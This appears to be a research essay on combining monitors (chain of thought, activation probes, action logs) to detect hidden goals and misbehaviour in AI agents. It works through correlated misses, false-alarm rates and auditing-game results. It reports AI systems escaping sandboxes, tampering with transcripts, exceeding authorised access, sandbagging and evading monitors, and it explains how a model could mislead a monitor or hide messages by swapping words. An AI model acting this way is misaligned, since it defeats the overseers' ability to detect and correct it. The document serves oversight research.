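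Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), published after the Opus 5.5 card, describes Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. The cases found so far had minimal impact, and Anthropic considers them significantly less severe than its earlier incidents. The low impact is good evidence about the severity of these cases but weaker evidence about the model, because the same command on a more important server could have done much more damage.

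### Can a developer rate the risk without knowing the goal?

The theft calculation didn't depend on why the model tried to steal records. If a developer knows how often attempts happen and how often they succeed, it can estimate the harm without knowing the model's motives, as an insurer estimates car accidents without knowing each driver's. This works when conditions stay the same and harmful events are frequent enough to count.

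The rate at which a model attempts unauthorized actions in testing may not hold when conditions change. Suppose two models each attempted an unauthorized action in 1 of 10,000 test tasks. The first is careless and misreads its instructions at that rate under any conditions. The second takes credentials whenever it finds them unguarded, which happened in 1 of 10,000 tasks. Both are then moved to a job where every task comes with unguarded credentials. Based on the tested rate, a developer would expect 100 attempts from each model in a million tasks. The careless model makes 100, but the opportunistic one makes a million, which is 10,000 times as many as expected.

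The developer needs to know how the rate depends on the circumstances. On the predictive account, knowing this is much of what it means to know a goal, but the developer doesn't need to know the whole goal. If it had noticed that all of the second model's attempts involved unguarded credentials, it could have foreseen the problem without determining the model's ultimate goal.

Judgements about goals already influence how developers interpret misbehaviour. Anthropic has acknowledged that one of its models was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but denied that this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. It said it was fairly confident that such actions by Mythos Preview were attempts to do the user's task by unwanted means, and didn't serve a hidden goal. If that judgement is wrong, the same misbehaviour should worry people much more.

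A developer can try to show that a model couldn't do serious harm, whatever its goals. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) found strong reassurance of this kind for Claude Opus 4, though only against harms that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without detection. But if the evidence of inability comes only from behavioural tests, the developer has to assume that the model cooperated with them, which is an assumption about what the model was trying to do.

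Limits on access don't depend on the model's cooperation. A model without credentials or a network connection can do little damage even if its goals are harmful, provided it can't break out. That condition is less safe to assume now that models can find unknown flaws in well-protected browsers and operating systems. A developer can compensate with stricter isolation, but an agent that can't reach anything important also can't do most of the work customers want from it.

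## When a second channel adds information

In the table of four agents, the chain of thought distinguished X from the other three and the probe distinguished Y, while behaviour under test separated none of them. Combining the channels separates two agents if at least one channel does, which gives the groups {X}, {Y} and {W, Z}. The combined channels still don't distinguish W, the only agent that wants working code, from Z.

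### What a new monitor has to separate

Mahran calls a combined grouping of this kind a *join*, and writes the join of the partitions Π₁ and Π₂ as Π₁ ∨ Π₂. Adding a monitor with partition Πₙ₊₁ makes a set of *n* monitors more discriminating if and only if there are two inputs, *s* and *s*′, that

- share a cell of Π₁ ∨ … ∨ Πₙ, and
- lie in different cells of Πₙ₊₁.

A new monitor adds information only if it can distinguish two agents that none of the existing monitors can tell apart. Neither a second probe that flags only Y nor fifty more tests that all four agents pass would add anything to the developer's three channels. A monitor that missed both X and Y would still be worth adding if it could tell W from Z.

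Two monitors together can make finer distinctions than either can alone. In Mahran's example of worked solutions, the judge that reads only the final answer can distinguish ten groups, and an observer that reads only whether the reasoning is valid can distinguish two. Together they can tell all twenty solutions apart. With both in use, an examinee that hides its ability to read the reasoning by always replying with a valid solution fails on the ten flawed ones. However, an examinee that really can't read the reasoning fails on the same ten, so failing them doesn't prove concealment.

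Two channels together can answer a question even when neither provides evidence about it alone. Suppose an agent reports whether it ran the full set of tests or only the quick ones, and a log records which it actually ran. If all four combinations of report and log entry are equally common, neither the report nor the log alone changes the probability that the agent is telling the truth, but comparing them shows whether it is.

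A monitor can meet Mahran's criterion and still be useless to the developer. For example, a monitor that detects which programming language an agent is using separates many pairs of systems that the other monitors can't tell apart, but it provides no information about test gaming. A new monitor helps specify a goal only if it separates two systems whose goals differ.

A monitor that fails the criterion can also still be useful, because the criterion assumes that a monitor either always or never detects a given difference, while real monitors make random errors. If a monitor catches a certain kind of gaming four times out of five, and its errors are independent from run to run, running it twice catches 96 per cent of cases, even though the second run can't detect any kind of gaming that the first couldn't. For noisy monitors, the developer also needs to know how often their errors coincide.

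### How much two monitors miss together

Suppose two monitors each miss 20 per cent of gamed runs. If they are *conditionally independent*, a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely among gamed runs, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If each has miss rate *m* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then

P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of cases and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of cases get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12 per cent, three times as many. With a correlation of 1, it is 20 per cent, so the second monitor catches nothing new.

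Two monitors' misses can be correlated even if neither monitor affects the other. Suppose a third of gamed runs are subtle and the rest are blatant. Each monitor catches every blatant run and independently misses 60 per cent of the subtle ones. Each then misses 20 per cent of gamed runs overall, and both miss ⅓ × 0.6² = 12 per cent, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. A developer who tested the monitors only on blatant runs would never see either of them fail.

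Adding more monitors of the same kind would slowly reduce the 12 per cent, but only because each has some chance of catching a subtle run. If 5 per cent of gamed runs come from agents like Z, which no monitor can distinguish from W, the joint miss rate can't fall below 5 per cent however many monitors the developer adds.

A weak monitor with independent errors can be a better addition than a strong one with correlated errors. If the first monitor misses 20 per cent of gamed runs, adding a second that also misses 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, leaves 12 per cent uncaught. Adding an independent monitor that misses 40 per cent leaves 8 per cent uncaught. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda making this case for interpretability, which Nanda thinks adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated".

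### False alarms and joint alarms

Flagging a run whenever either monitor raises an alarm also increases false alarms. If two independent monitors each flag 5 per cent of honest runs, together they flag 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent. Flagging a run only when both monitors raise an alarm reduces the false alarm rate to 0.25 per cent but misses more gamed runs.

The better rule depends on how much harm a miss does. The table below expresses that harm as an equivalent number of reviews. It uses the earlier example of 10,000 runs, 100 of them gamed, with independent monitors that each catch 80 per cent of the gamed runs, and assumes that a reviewer always recognises gaming.

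| Review a run if | Gamed runs caught | Honest runs reviewed | Total cost if a miss costs 20 reviews | Total cost if a miss costs 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first monitor flags it | 80 | 495 | 975 | 2,575 |
| either monitor flags it | 96 | 965 | 1,141 | 1,461 |
| both monitors flag it | 64 | 25 | 809 | 3,689 |

If missing a gamed run is as bad for the developer as doing 20 reviews, the second monitor is most useful for clearing false alarms. Using it to catch more gamed runs makes the developer worse off than having one monitor. If a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, the developer should review every run that either monitor flags.

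Two independent alarms are much stronger evidence than one. Each has a likelihood ratio of 16, so together they multiply the prior odds of gaming, 1 to 99, by 256. This raises the probability of gaming to about 72 per cent, compared with 14 per cent after a single alarm. If the monitors' errors instead have a correlation of 0.5 on both gamed and honest runs, both monitors raise an alarm on 72 gamed runs and about 260 honest ones, so the probability of gaming after two alarms is only 22 per cent. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would overestimate that probability more than threefold.

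The correlation between two monitors' misses is hard to measure because it takes runs that are known to be gamed and that both monitors have judged. In 25 such runs, a developer would expect one joint miss if the monitors were independent and three if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If researchers identify gamed runs by reading the chain of thought, they leave out those whose text reveals nothing, so joint misses on those runs aren't counted.

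Developers therefore usually have to assume that monitoring channels fail somewhat independently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends several layers of monitoring that "hopefully have uncorrelated failure modes", but this lack of correlation has not been established.

### Why monitors miss the same things

The same computation produces both an agent's reasoning and its answer. If the agent misreads the specification, its reasoning and its code are likely to contain the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't confirm that either is right. Li and colleagues describe oversight of an agent as a chain from internal computation through reasoning and action to monitoring. They point out that each link has its own limits, but a failure at an early link can also carry through to all the later ones.

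The same training process also shapes all of a model's channels. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing how models respond to being tested, warns that developers can end up training against a published detection method. A model may then stop writing that it recognises a test, or lose the internal features a probe looks for, but still behave differently in tests. The paper's proposed remedies include keeping some detection methods secret and changing them regularly, though it describes these as only partial protection.

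Suppose training would produce agent W in 70 cases out of 100 and agents X, Y and Z in 10 cases each. An agent that raises no flag then has a 10 in 80 chance of being Z, or 12.5 per cent. Now suppose the developer trains the model until the flags disappear, and this turns half of the X and Y cases into W and the other half into Z, leaving 80 cases of W and 20 of Z. Fewer agents are gaming the tests than before, but none of those that do raises a flag, and the chance that an unflagged agent is Z has risen to 20 per cent.

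Related models may also share blind spots when they act as monitors. A 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, cited by Mahran, found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to candidates whose mistakes resemble its own. Anwar and colleagues recommend a monitor that resembles the monitored model, but that monitor may therefore make the same mistakes. A developer could pair it with a monitor from a different model family, though even unrelated developers train their models on much of the same text.

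Monitors of different channels can inherit the same errors from their labels. If GPT-4o tends to misclassify a certain kind of conversation, the high-stakes probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained on its examples may have learned the same error, and adding GPT-4o as a text monitor wouldn't correct it.

### Failures that alignment techniques share

Like stacked monitors, stacked safety techniques add less protection when their failures are correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) considers ten techniques that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 10 per cent, and a single technique with a 1 per cent chance of failing would be a tenth as likely to fail.

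Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques, mostly training methods, against seven conditions that could make them fail, to find out how much their weaknesses overlap. Three of the techniques are already easy to use: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and that training on human ratings is vulnerable to all of these except collusion between AI systems. They attribute the overlap to a shared training process, in which a model learns most of its abilities from large amounts of text and developers then adjust its behaviour.

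Other pairs of techniques complement each other. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which Dung and Mai think could expose a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims. In *representation engineering*, researchers find directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Dung and Mai think a pretending system might fool this method, but they consider the method resistant to most of the conditions that threaten debate. Together, the two techniques cover every condition except dangerous generalisation from training, to which six of the seven techniques are vulnerable.

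These are two researchers' judgements, not test results, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Some of the entries are uncertain even by the researchers' own account. For example, their table lists *iterated amplification*, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception, but their text says it may be prone to deception.

Dung and Mai don't include monitoring in their comparison, so they don't directly estimate how often monitoring channels fail together. But a developer could apply their method to monitors by listing the conditions under which each would fail and checking which conditions are shared. Dung and Mai's concern that representation engineering might teach a system to deceive more effectively would also apply to probes if a developer used them in training.

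### Which channels may weaken together

For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They identified more than 20 ways oversight could weaken and rated many of them by likelihood and severity. The ratings cover the period before AI systems fully automate AI research, and "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75 per cent.

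Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative source at present, but one under significant pressure. They regard watching actions alone as a minimum level of oversight, which works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Methods that read a model's internals are a promising fallback but aren't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

The report examines each source of information separately, but several of the changes it describes could affect more than one:

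| Change | What it could weaken |
|---|---|
| Models recognise tests more often | behavioural tests, and training for honesty if models also recognise when they are in training |
| Reasoning moves from text into internal states | the chain of thought, and messages between agents if these also stop being text |
| Models store memories as numbers instead of text | monitoring during use, and investigations after an incident |
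| Models keep changing their weights during use | audits done before release, and probes fitted to earlier activations |
| Tasks become harder for people to understand | people's judgement of both reasoning and actions |

The right-hand column is partly inference. Even Taylor, the report's lead author, treats it as an open question which monitoring methods are likely to fail together or degrade for the same reasons. He includes it in a personal list of research he would like to see.

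Redwood Research (2026) gives a clearer example of one change that would affect two sources at once. It warns that some new architectures could quickly make both reasoning and communication much harder to monitor, because they let a model compute in loops without producing readable text or let agents send each other internal states. The activations would still exist, so the chain of thought and activations don't fail for all the same reasons. But existing methods for interpreting activations might not work on a model that no longer needs to express its reasoning in words.

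UK AISI adds that these pressures could compound, and that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure the properties that monitoring depends on. Losing both channels at once would be especially easy to miss, because if the text monitor and the probe both raise fewer alarms after an update, the developer may conclude that the model now behaves better.

Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative and fragile channels out of training, so that developers can use them as an independent check. They specify that a held-out channel should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the channels used in training. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a developer penalises suspicious reasoning and holds a probe out of training, but the probe mostly responds to activations computed while the model writes a suspicious sentence. Once the model stops writing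 such sentences, the probe will stop raising alarms, even though the developer never trained against it.

### What a system can hide in a channel it controls

An agent may also exploit what the monitors miss. Mahran considers a system that can make one channel, *j*, show any reading it chooses, while all the other channels show their true readings. Let *s* be what the system is actually doing, *s*′ what it wants the monitor to believe, and *U* the join of the other channels. The system can mislead the monitor if and only if

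*s* ≡ᵤ *s*′ and *s* ≢ⱼ *s*′

The first condition means that the two situations look the same on the other channels, and the second means that they look different on the controlled channel. A system can therefore mislead the monitor only about differences that no other channel shows.

Suppose a coding agent opens a file of expected answers, copies them into its program, and writes that it worked from the specification alone. A log of every file the agent opens would contradict that statement. If the scaffolding logs only the files the agent changes, the monitor has no evidence that the statement is false.

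Mahran's result requires the monitor to check the channels against each other. Two separate monitors, each with its own alarm, may miss the contradiction between the agent's statement and the log. The statement looks innocent on its own, and so does the log, because honest agents open test files all the time.

Comparing an agent's text with its commands is fairly easy, since "I ran the tests" clearly doesn't fit a log without a test command. Comparing its text with its activations is much harder, because nobody has a complete account of which activations correspond to which statements. If a probe flags deception while the chain of thought looks honest, the agent may be concealing something or the probe may be wrong.

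Deception in one channel also has to leave the others unaffected, which is doubtful when the same model produces them all. A model that changes its reasoning to hide something may change its answer as well. Its written reasoning is also part of the input for later tokens, so a false statement there can alter the activations that a probe reads. Mahran notes that these effects can expose a deception or make the other channels fit it.

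A 2025 experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel, which Mahran discusses, illustrates both requirements. They told models to underperform on purpose, and a monitor looked for answers that didn't fit the written reasoning. When the models successfully underperformed without knowing about the monitor, it approved 2 to 6 per cent of their attempts. That rose to 16 to 36 per cent when they knew about it and tried to hide what they were doing. The monitor still caught most attempts, although the models wrote both channels it compared.

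Most of the models also became less successful at underperforming when they tried to hide it. Mahran suggests that changing the reasoning may have disturbed the answers, while the experimenters think the goals of underperforming and hiding it interfered with each other, and the results fit either explanation.

A system could also use a channel it controls to send a hidden message. For example, an agent might signal to another by swapping the words "fix" and "repair". A monitor that tracks only the meaning of a sentence can't detect this. A second monitor that tracks word choice can, if the agent normally prefers one of the words. If the agent normally uses each word half the time, swapping them leaves the frequencies unchanged, and no single output looks unusual even with the second monitor. The sender is guaranteed to go undetected, regardless of its normal habits, only if the monitor can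 never distinguish an altered output from the original.

### How far each channel lies outside the system's control

An agent fully controls its closing message. Asking it to explain itself only adds another message that it fully controls, so Mahran doesn't count the explanation as an independent channel. The chain of thought used to be harder for models to control, but OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that this is changing.

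Actions differ from reasoning because an agent can't get their effects without taking them. To delete a file, for example, it has to issue a command that deletes it. It can disguise the command's purpose or spread the work over many harmless-looking steps, but it can't omit the command as it could omit a sentence from its reasoning.

A record of an agent's actions is only as reliable as the system that keeps it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had made small alterations to roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the log on a separate machine that the agent can't write to, or by using records that other systems create anyway, such as a database server's query log.

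A model may have some influence over its activations, though it doesn't choose them the way it chooses a sentence. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, found slight control in three of ten open-weight models, none of which learned to lower a safety monitor's score. Training is probably the greater threat to a probe's independence, since it can change what the activations represent even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

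The channels that are hardest for an agent to falsify may not be the most informative about its goals. A database server's log can show that an agent read customer records, whatever the agent writes about it, but not why it read them or what it would do with broader access. The agent's written reasoning could reveal both, but the agent has much more control over that reasoning than over the log.

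## How combined monitoring has performed in tests

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other groups try to discover it. These games are the closest experiments have come to testing whether an overseer can find a model's goal. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded. Four teams then studied the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

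Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features that people can try to interpret. The result suggests that access beyond a model's outputs helps, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed. Training data isn't one of the three channels, and a team that found documents about flaws in reward models had already learned a good part of the answer. The result also comes from only four teams.

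Anthropic's later exercise with Claude Haiku 3.5 comes closer to isolating what the activations contribute, because the AI auditor had no access to training data. Descriptions of the activations made the auditor at least four times as likely to find a target that really was a goal, though it still failed in most attempts.

The planted objective was also fairly easy to trace because it caused dozens of odd habits. An auditor who notices chocolate in a vegetable recipe can look for what connects it to the other oddities. An objective that affects one decision in a million gives auditors far less evidence. To learn how often auditors find goals that aren't there, researchers would have to give them models with no planted objective and count how many they wrongly report as having one.

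### Text, activations and both together

Most other comparisons of channels have used acts or inputs as their targets. Gao compared monitors on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the monitor had to predict | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether a conversation is high-stakes | input |
| LASR | whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | act |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in a tool's output | act |
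| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a web agent will fail at its task | outcome of acts |

For each target, Gao built a text monitor, an activation monitor and a joint monitor that combined their scores. The text monitors read the visible conversation or history, not a chain of thought. On high-stakes conversations, the text monitor used only the words that appeared. On the other benchmarks, it also used predictions from a larger language model, Qwen-14B.

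Gao then set each monitor's threshold in advance, aiming for false alarms on no more than 5 per cent of harmless cases. At that setting, the monitors performed as follows on new cases:

| Target | Monitor | AUROC | Target cases caught | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% |
| | activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| | both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% |
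| Refusals | text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% |
| | activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% |
| | both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Obeying hidden instructions | text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| | activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| | both | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0.0% |

The joint monitor's detection rate for high-stakes conversations was 26 percentage points higher than the text monitor's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15 to 43 points. For refusals, it also did better than the text monitor, but it caught no more than the activation monitor and raised slightly more false alarms, so adding text to the activation monitor brought no benefit. For hidden instructions, the joint monitor caught one of the 38 cases, while each of the other monitors caught two.

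The gain also depended on how many false alarms the overseer would accept. When Gao raised the target false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the joint monitor's lead over the text monitor on high-stakes conversations shrank to 8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. A better text monitor might have reduced the lead further, since counting words is a crude way to judge whether a conversation is high-stakes. A reader with unlimited computing power could have computed everything in the activations from the text, so the gains are only relative to the particular monitors tested.

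About a fifth of the requests in the refusal test had also appeared in the training data. Gao repeated the comparison on the 762 requests that hadn't. The joint monitor still caught 71 per cent of refusals, 8 points more than the text monitor, so the overlap doesn't explain the improvement.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The actual false alarm rates for high-stakes conversations were far below 5 per cent because Gao chose the thresholds cautiously. Suppose an overseer scores 59 harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the highest score. If more than 5 per cent of all harmless conversations scored above that threshold, the chance of drawing none of them in the sample would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The overseer therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless conversations to be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is 5 per cent or less.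 For a rate of 1 per cent, the overseer needs 299.

Gao had 69 such cases for high-stakes conversations, only just enough, so the threshold had to be the highest score. A larger sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold and caught more. Catching 64.2 per cent with 0.7 per cent false alarms is therefore a better result than it first appears.

Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for the web agent and therefore set no threshold, even though the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. Without a threshold, the monitors could not raise any alarms, so Gao does not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

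### Why good ranking can make a poor alarm

AUROC counts every pair of a bad case and a harmless one equally, but the threshold for an alarm depends mostly on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. For example, a monitor might score 100 honest runs of a coding agent and 20 gamed ones. Eight honest runs score higher than all the gamed runs, perhaps because they involve unusual test files, and the other 92 score lower than all of them. A random gamed run then outscores a random honest one 92 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But an overseer who can accept false alarms on only 5 of the 100 honest runs has to set the threshold among those eight, and will catch no gamed runs.

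On AgentDojo, an activation monitor that averaged over the agent's whole input had an AUROC of 0.922, the highest of any monitor Gao tried. But at the 5 per cent setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed a hidden instruction, and at the 10 per cent setting it caught four.

Training a monitor to work better as an alarm can even worsen its overall ranking of cases, which AUROC measures. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao optimised a monitor only for low false alarm rates. Its AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.934 for the original monitor. But when both were set for a 10 per cent false alarm rate, the new monitor caught 81 per cent of refusals instead of 78, and its actual false alarm rate was 6.7 per cent instead of 8.7. A developer who chose between them by AUROC would have picked the monitor that performed worse at this setting. The finding is tentative, because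 Gao had already seen the test results, and the same approach failed when the target was 5 per cent.

### How false alarms accumulate

The AgentDojo result has a second cause. Gao let the agent, which ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each case up to ten times. The AUROC of 0.922 compares single attempts, but someone who has to review a case pays for a false alarm on any of them. If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten is

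1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on each call, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent after twenty calls. A coding agent that makes 200 tool calls would almost certainly trigger one. To keep the rate for the whole run at 5 per cent, the developer would need a rate of about 1 in 3,900 for each call.

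Real scores usually aren't independent. An odd file that raises the score on one call will probably raise it on the next. In the extreme case where all ten attempts get the same score, the rate stays at 5 per cent. The figures above are therefore not forecasts, but they show why a false alarm rate means little unless we know whether it is per token, per call, per run or per task.

More chances to notice a bad act can also help a monitor catch it. A monitor with an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each step of a ten-step intrusion has a 97 per cent chance of noticing at least one. This helps most with long intrusions and hardly at all with single-step acts, such as special-casing two dates.

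Thresholds may also stop working on new cases. On AgentDojo, the text, activation and joint monitors that Gao set for 10 per cent false alarms produced between 18.7 and 20 per cent. Gao calculates that a rate of at least 18.7 per cent would occur by chance less than once in 500 times if the new cases resembled the old ones, so they probably differed. When the text monitor was set for 5 per cent false alarms, all its false alarms came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack. It wrongly flagged 14 per cent of harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7 per cent of all harmless cases.

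These AgentDojo results are a poor basis for estimating how often activation monitors fail, because they cover one small model and one kind of attack, and include only 38 cases of obedience to hidden instructions, when Gao had planned for at least 40. But the joint monitor's failure to improve on text alone wasn't simply bad luck in those 38 cases, since it had also scored a lower AUROC (0.888) than text alone (0.902) in Gao's earlier checks on the training cases.

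### When reading the reasoning made a monitor worse

In a security simulation by UK AISI, a monitor missed more violations when it was given a second channel. GPT-6 Astra committed violations in some of its runs, and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had to find them. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it read only the log of actions and 51 per cent when it also read the full chain of thought. The simulation tested the detection of actions rather than goals, and it involved no real systems.

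According to Exame, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, does not give the number of records behind this comparison or explain the decline. If both percentages are rounded shares of the same set of records, there were at least 37 records, because no smaller number can produce both 19 and 51 per cent. Even with only 37 independent records, a difference of 32 points would be unlikely to be due to chance. But if the records were many repetitions of a few scenarios, one persuasive line of reasoning could account for much of the difference.

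A perfect monitor can't do worse with more information, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. The drop in performance must therefore come from how this monitor used the extra information. It may have accepted a plausible excuse in the reasoning. UK AISI also raises the possibility that models from the same family have the same blind spots. GPT-6.2 Astra may be less likely to notice what is wrong with a bad argument that it would have made itself.

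The monitor may also have become less likely to flag any record, harmless or not, in which case its false alarms would have fallen too. Suppose it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless records when it read only actions, and 1 per cent when it also read the reasoning. The likelihood ratio of an alarm would then have risen from 0.81 / 0.10, or about 8, to 0.49 / 0.01, or 49. The overseer could lower the threshold and might end up with a better monitor than before. If false alarms had stayed at 10 per cent, the ratio would have fallen to about 5, and adding the reasoning would clearly have made the monitor worse. The monitor missed more violations, but the miss rates alone don't establish that it got worse at telling violations from harmless acts.

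The natural next step would be to give the same records to monitors from other developers. But OpenAI had temporarily asked UK AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. According to Exame, UK AISI believes this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

An overseer can use the reasoning without losing violations that the action log reveals by running two copies of the monitor, one that reads only the actions and one that reads both the actions and the reasoning. If an alarm from either copy triggers a review, the pair misses at most 19 per cent of the violations, however often the reasoning misleads the second copy. Using both copies also produces extra false alarms, at a combined rate no higher than the sum of the two monitors' rates.

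### When reasoning helps

A model's written reasoning can give a monitor better evidence than its actions alone. Exame mentions tests, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor of actions had missed. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, but monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

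Astra's reasoning is unlikely to be generally useless to a monitor. In other UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2 per cent of runs. Financial Express reports that the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. An agent's acknowledgement that a command wasn't authorised is about the most useful text a monitor could have when judging that command. But the agent can then write a justification for going ahead, which a lenient monitor may accept.

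The risk of missing misbehaviour is greatest when the actions look harmless by themselves. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitors may miss misbehaviour when little besides the written reasoning reveals it. A separate action monitor offers little protection in such cases, because the action log contains too little to contradict an innocent explanation.

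A comparison by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, helps explain when text is useful for monitoring. They tested whether monitors could detect that a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. Some models wrote out their reasoning, while others used *latent* reasoning, in which the model feeds its internal state from one step directly into the next instead of turning it into a word.

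All the hints gave the correct answer, which made it harder for the monitor to detect when a model had used one. A monitor could usually detect the use of a wrong hint from the answer alone, because the models rarely chose that particular wrong answer unprompted. When the hint was correct, the monitor had to work out whether the model would have got the answer right anyway. Ferreira and colleagues checked this by running every question with and without the hint, but they showed the monitor only the run with the hint.

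On maths problems, written reasoning helped monitors a great deal. In one problem from the paper, John writes 20 pages a day, and the task is to work out how long he needs to write three books of 400 pages each. If the model's working leads to 30 days but it answers 60, as the user had suggested, a careful reader can see that the answer didn't come from the working. Monitors that read the written reasoning did about as well as a probe on the model's activations at the answer.

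Written reasoning helped less on commonsense questions, where several lines of reasoning can plausibly support the same answer. A model that has followed the hint can therefore write an argument that fits the hinted answer. Inferring the coding agent's goal seems closer to this case, since many sensible-looking arguments lead to the same edit.

### Monitoring models that reason without words

For models with latent reasoning, Ferreira and colleagues tried to recover what written reasoning might have revealed. They trained probes on the models' activations, and they also translated the hidden states into words and trained a language model to read the result. The probe on activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor across both tasks and all the kinds of reasoning. The translations worked about as well as the probe on maths questions, but not on commonsense questions.

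They conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. This is somewhat reassuring for overseers who fear a move away from readable reasoning, because at least one signal still worked without it. It is also a reason to keep activation monitors alongside text monitors while both still work, so that developers can check one against the other.

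These results offer only limited reassurance. The models had only about a billion parameters, and Ferreira and colleagues had fine-tuned them to follow hints, which raised their accuracy on questions with hints to above 90 per cent. They had also trained the probe on labelled examples of the same behaviour it was meant to detect. The monitors' performance fell on a different set of commonsense questions but largely held up on new maths problems. They scored the monitors by AUROC, which summarises performance across all alarm thresholds, so an overseer can't use the results to choose an acceptable threshold. They also compared the channels one at a time, so the study doesn't show what combining them would gain.

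### Layered monitors and real incidents

OpenAI monitors its own training runs, evaluations and internal coding agents with a system that combines several channels. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns, other models review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read a full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

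OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through this system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The system had to detect an act, this time a real one that no researcher had planted. But OpenAI already knew about the attack when it tested the new safeguards, and a replay of one attack can't give a false alarm rate. The result is also for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes, the reasoning or the tool calls each contributed to the alert.

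A live incident in September is better evidence in one respect, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. A model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to OpenAI's incident report, cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), the run continued for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it. Even with early detection, a faster agent would have had plenty of time to do harm.

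How much such layers catch depends on which runs the later layers read. Suppose the probes catch 64 per cent of bad runs, as Gao's joint monitor did with high-stakes conversations, and the reviewing models recognise 80 per cent of the bad runs they read. If the reviewers read only the runs the probes flag, the two layers together catch 51 per cent of bad runs, which is less than the probes catch alone, but they raise far fewer false alarms. If the reviewers also read runs the probes passed, they can catch some of the bad runs the probes missed, but the developer has to pay for much more reading.

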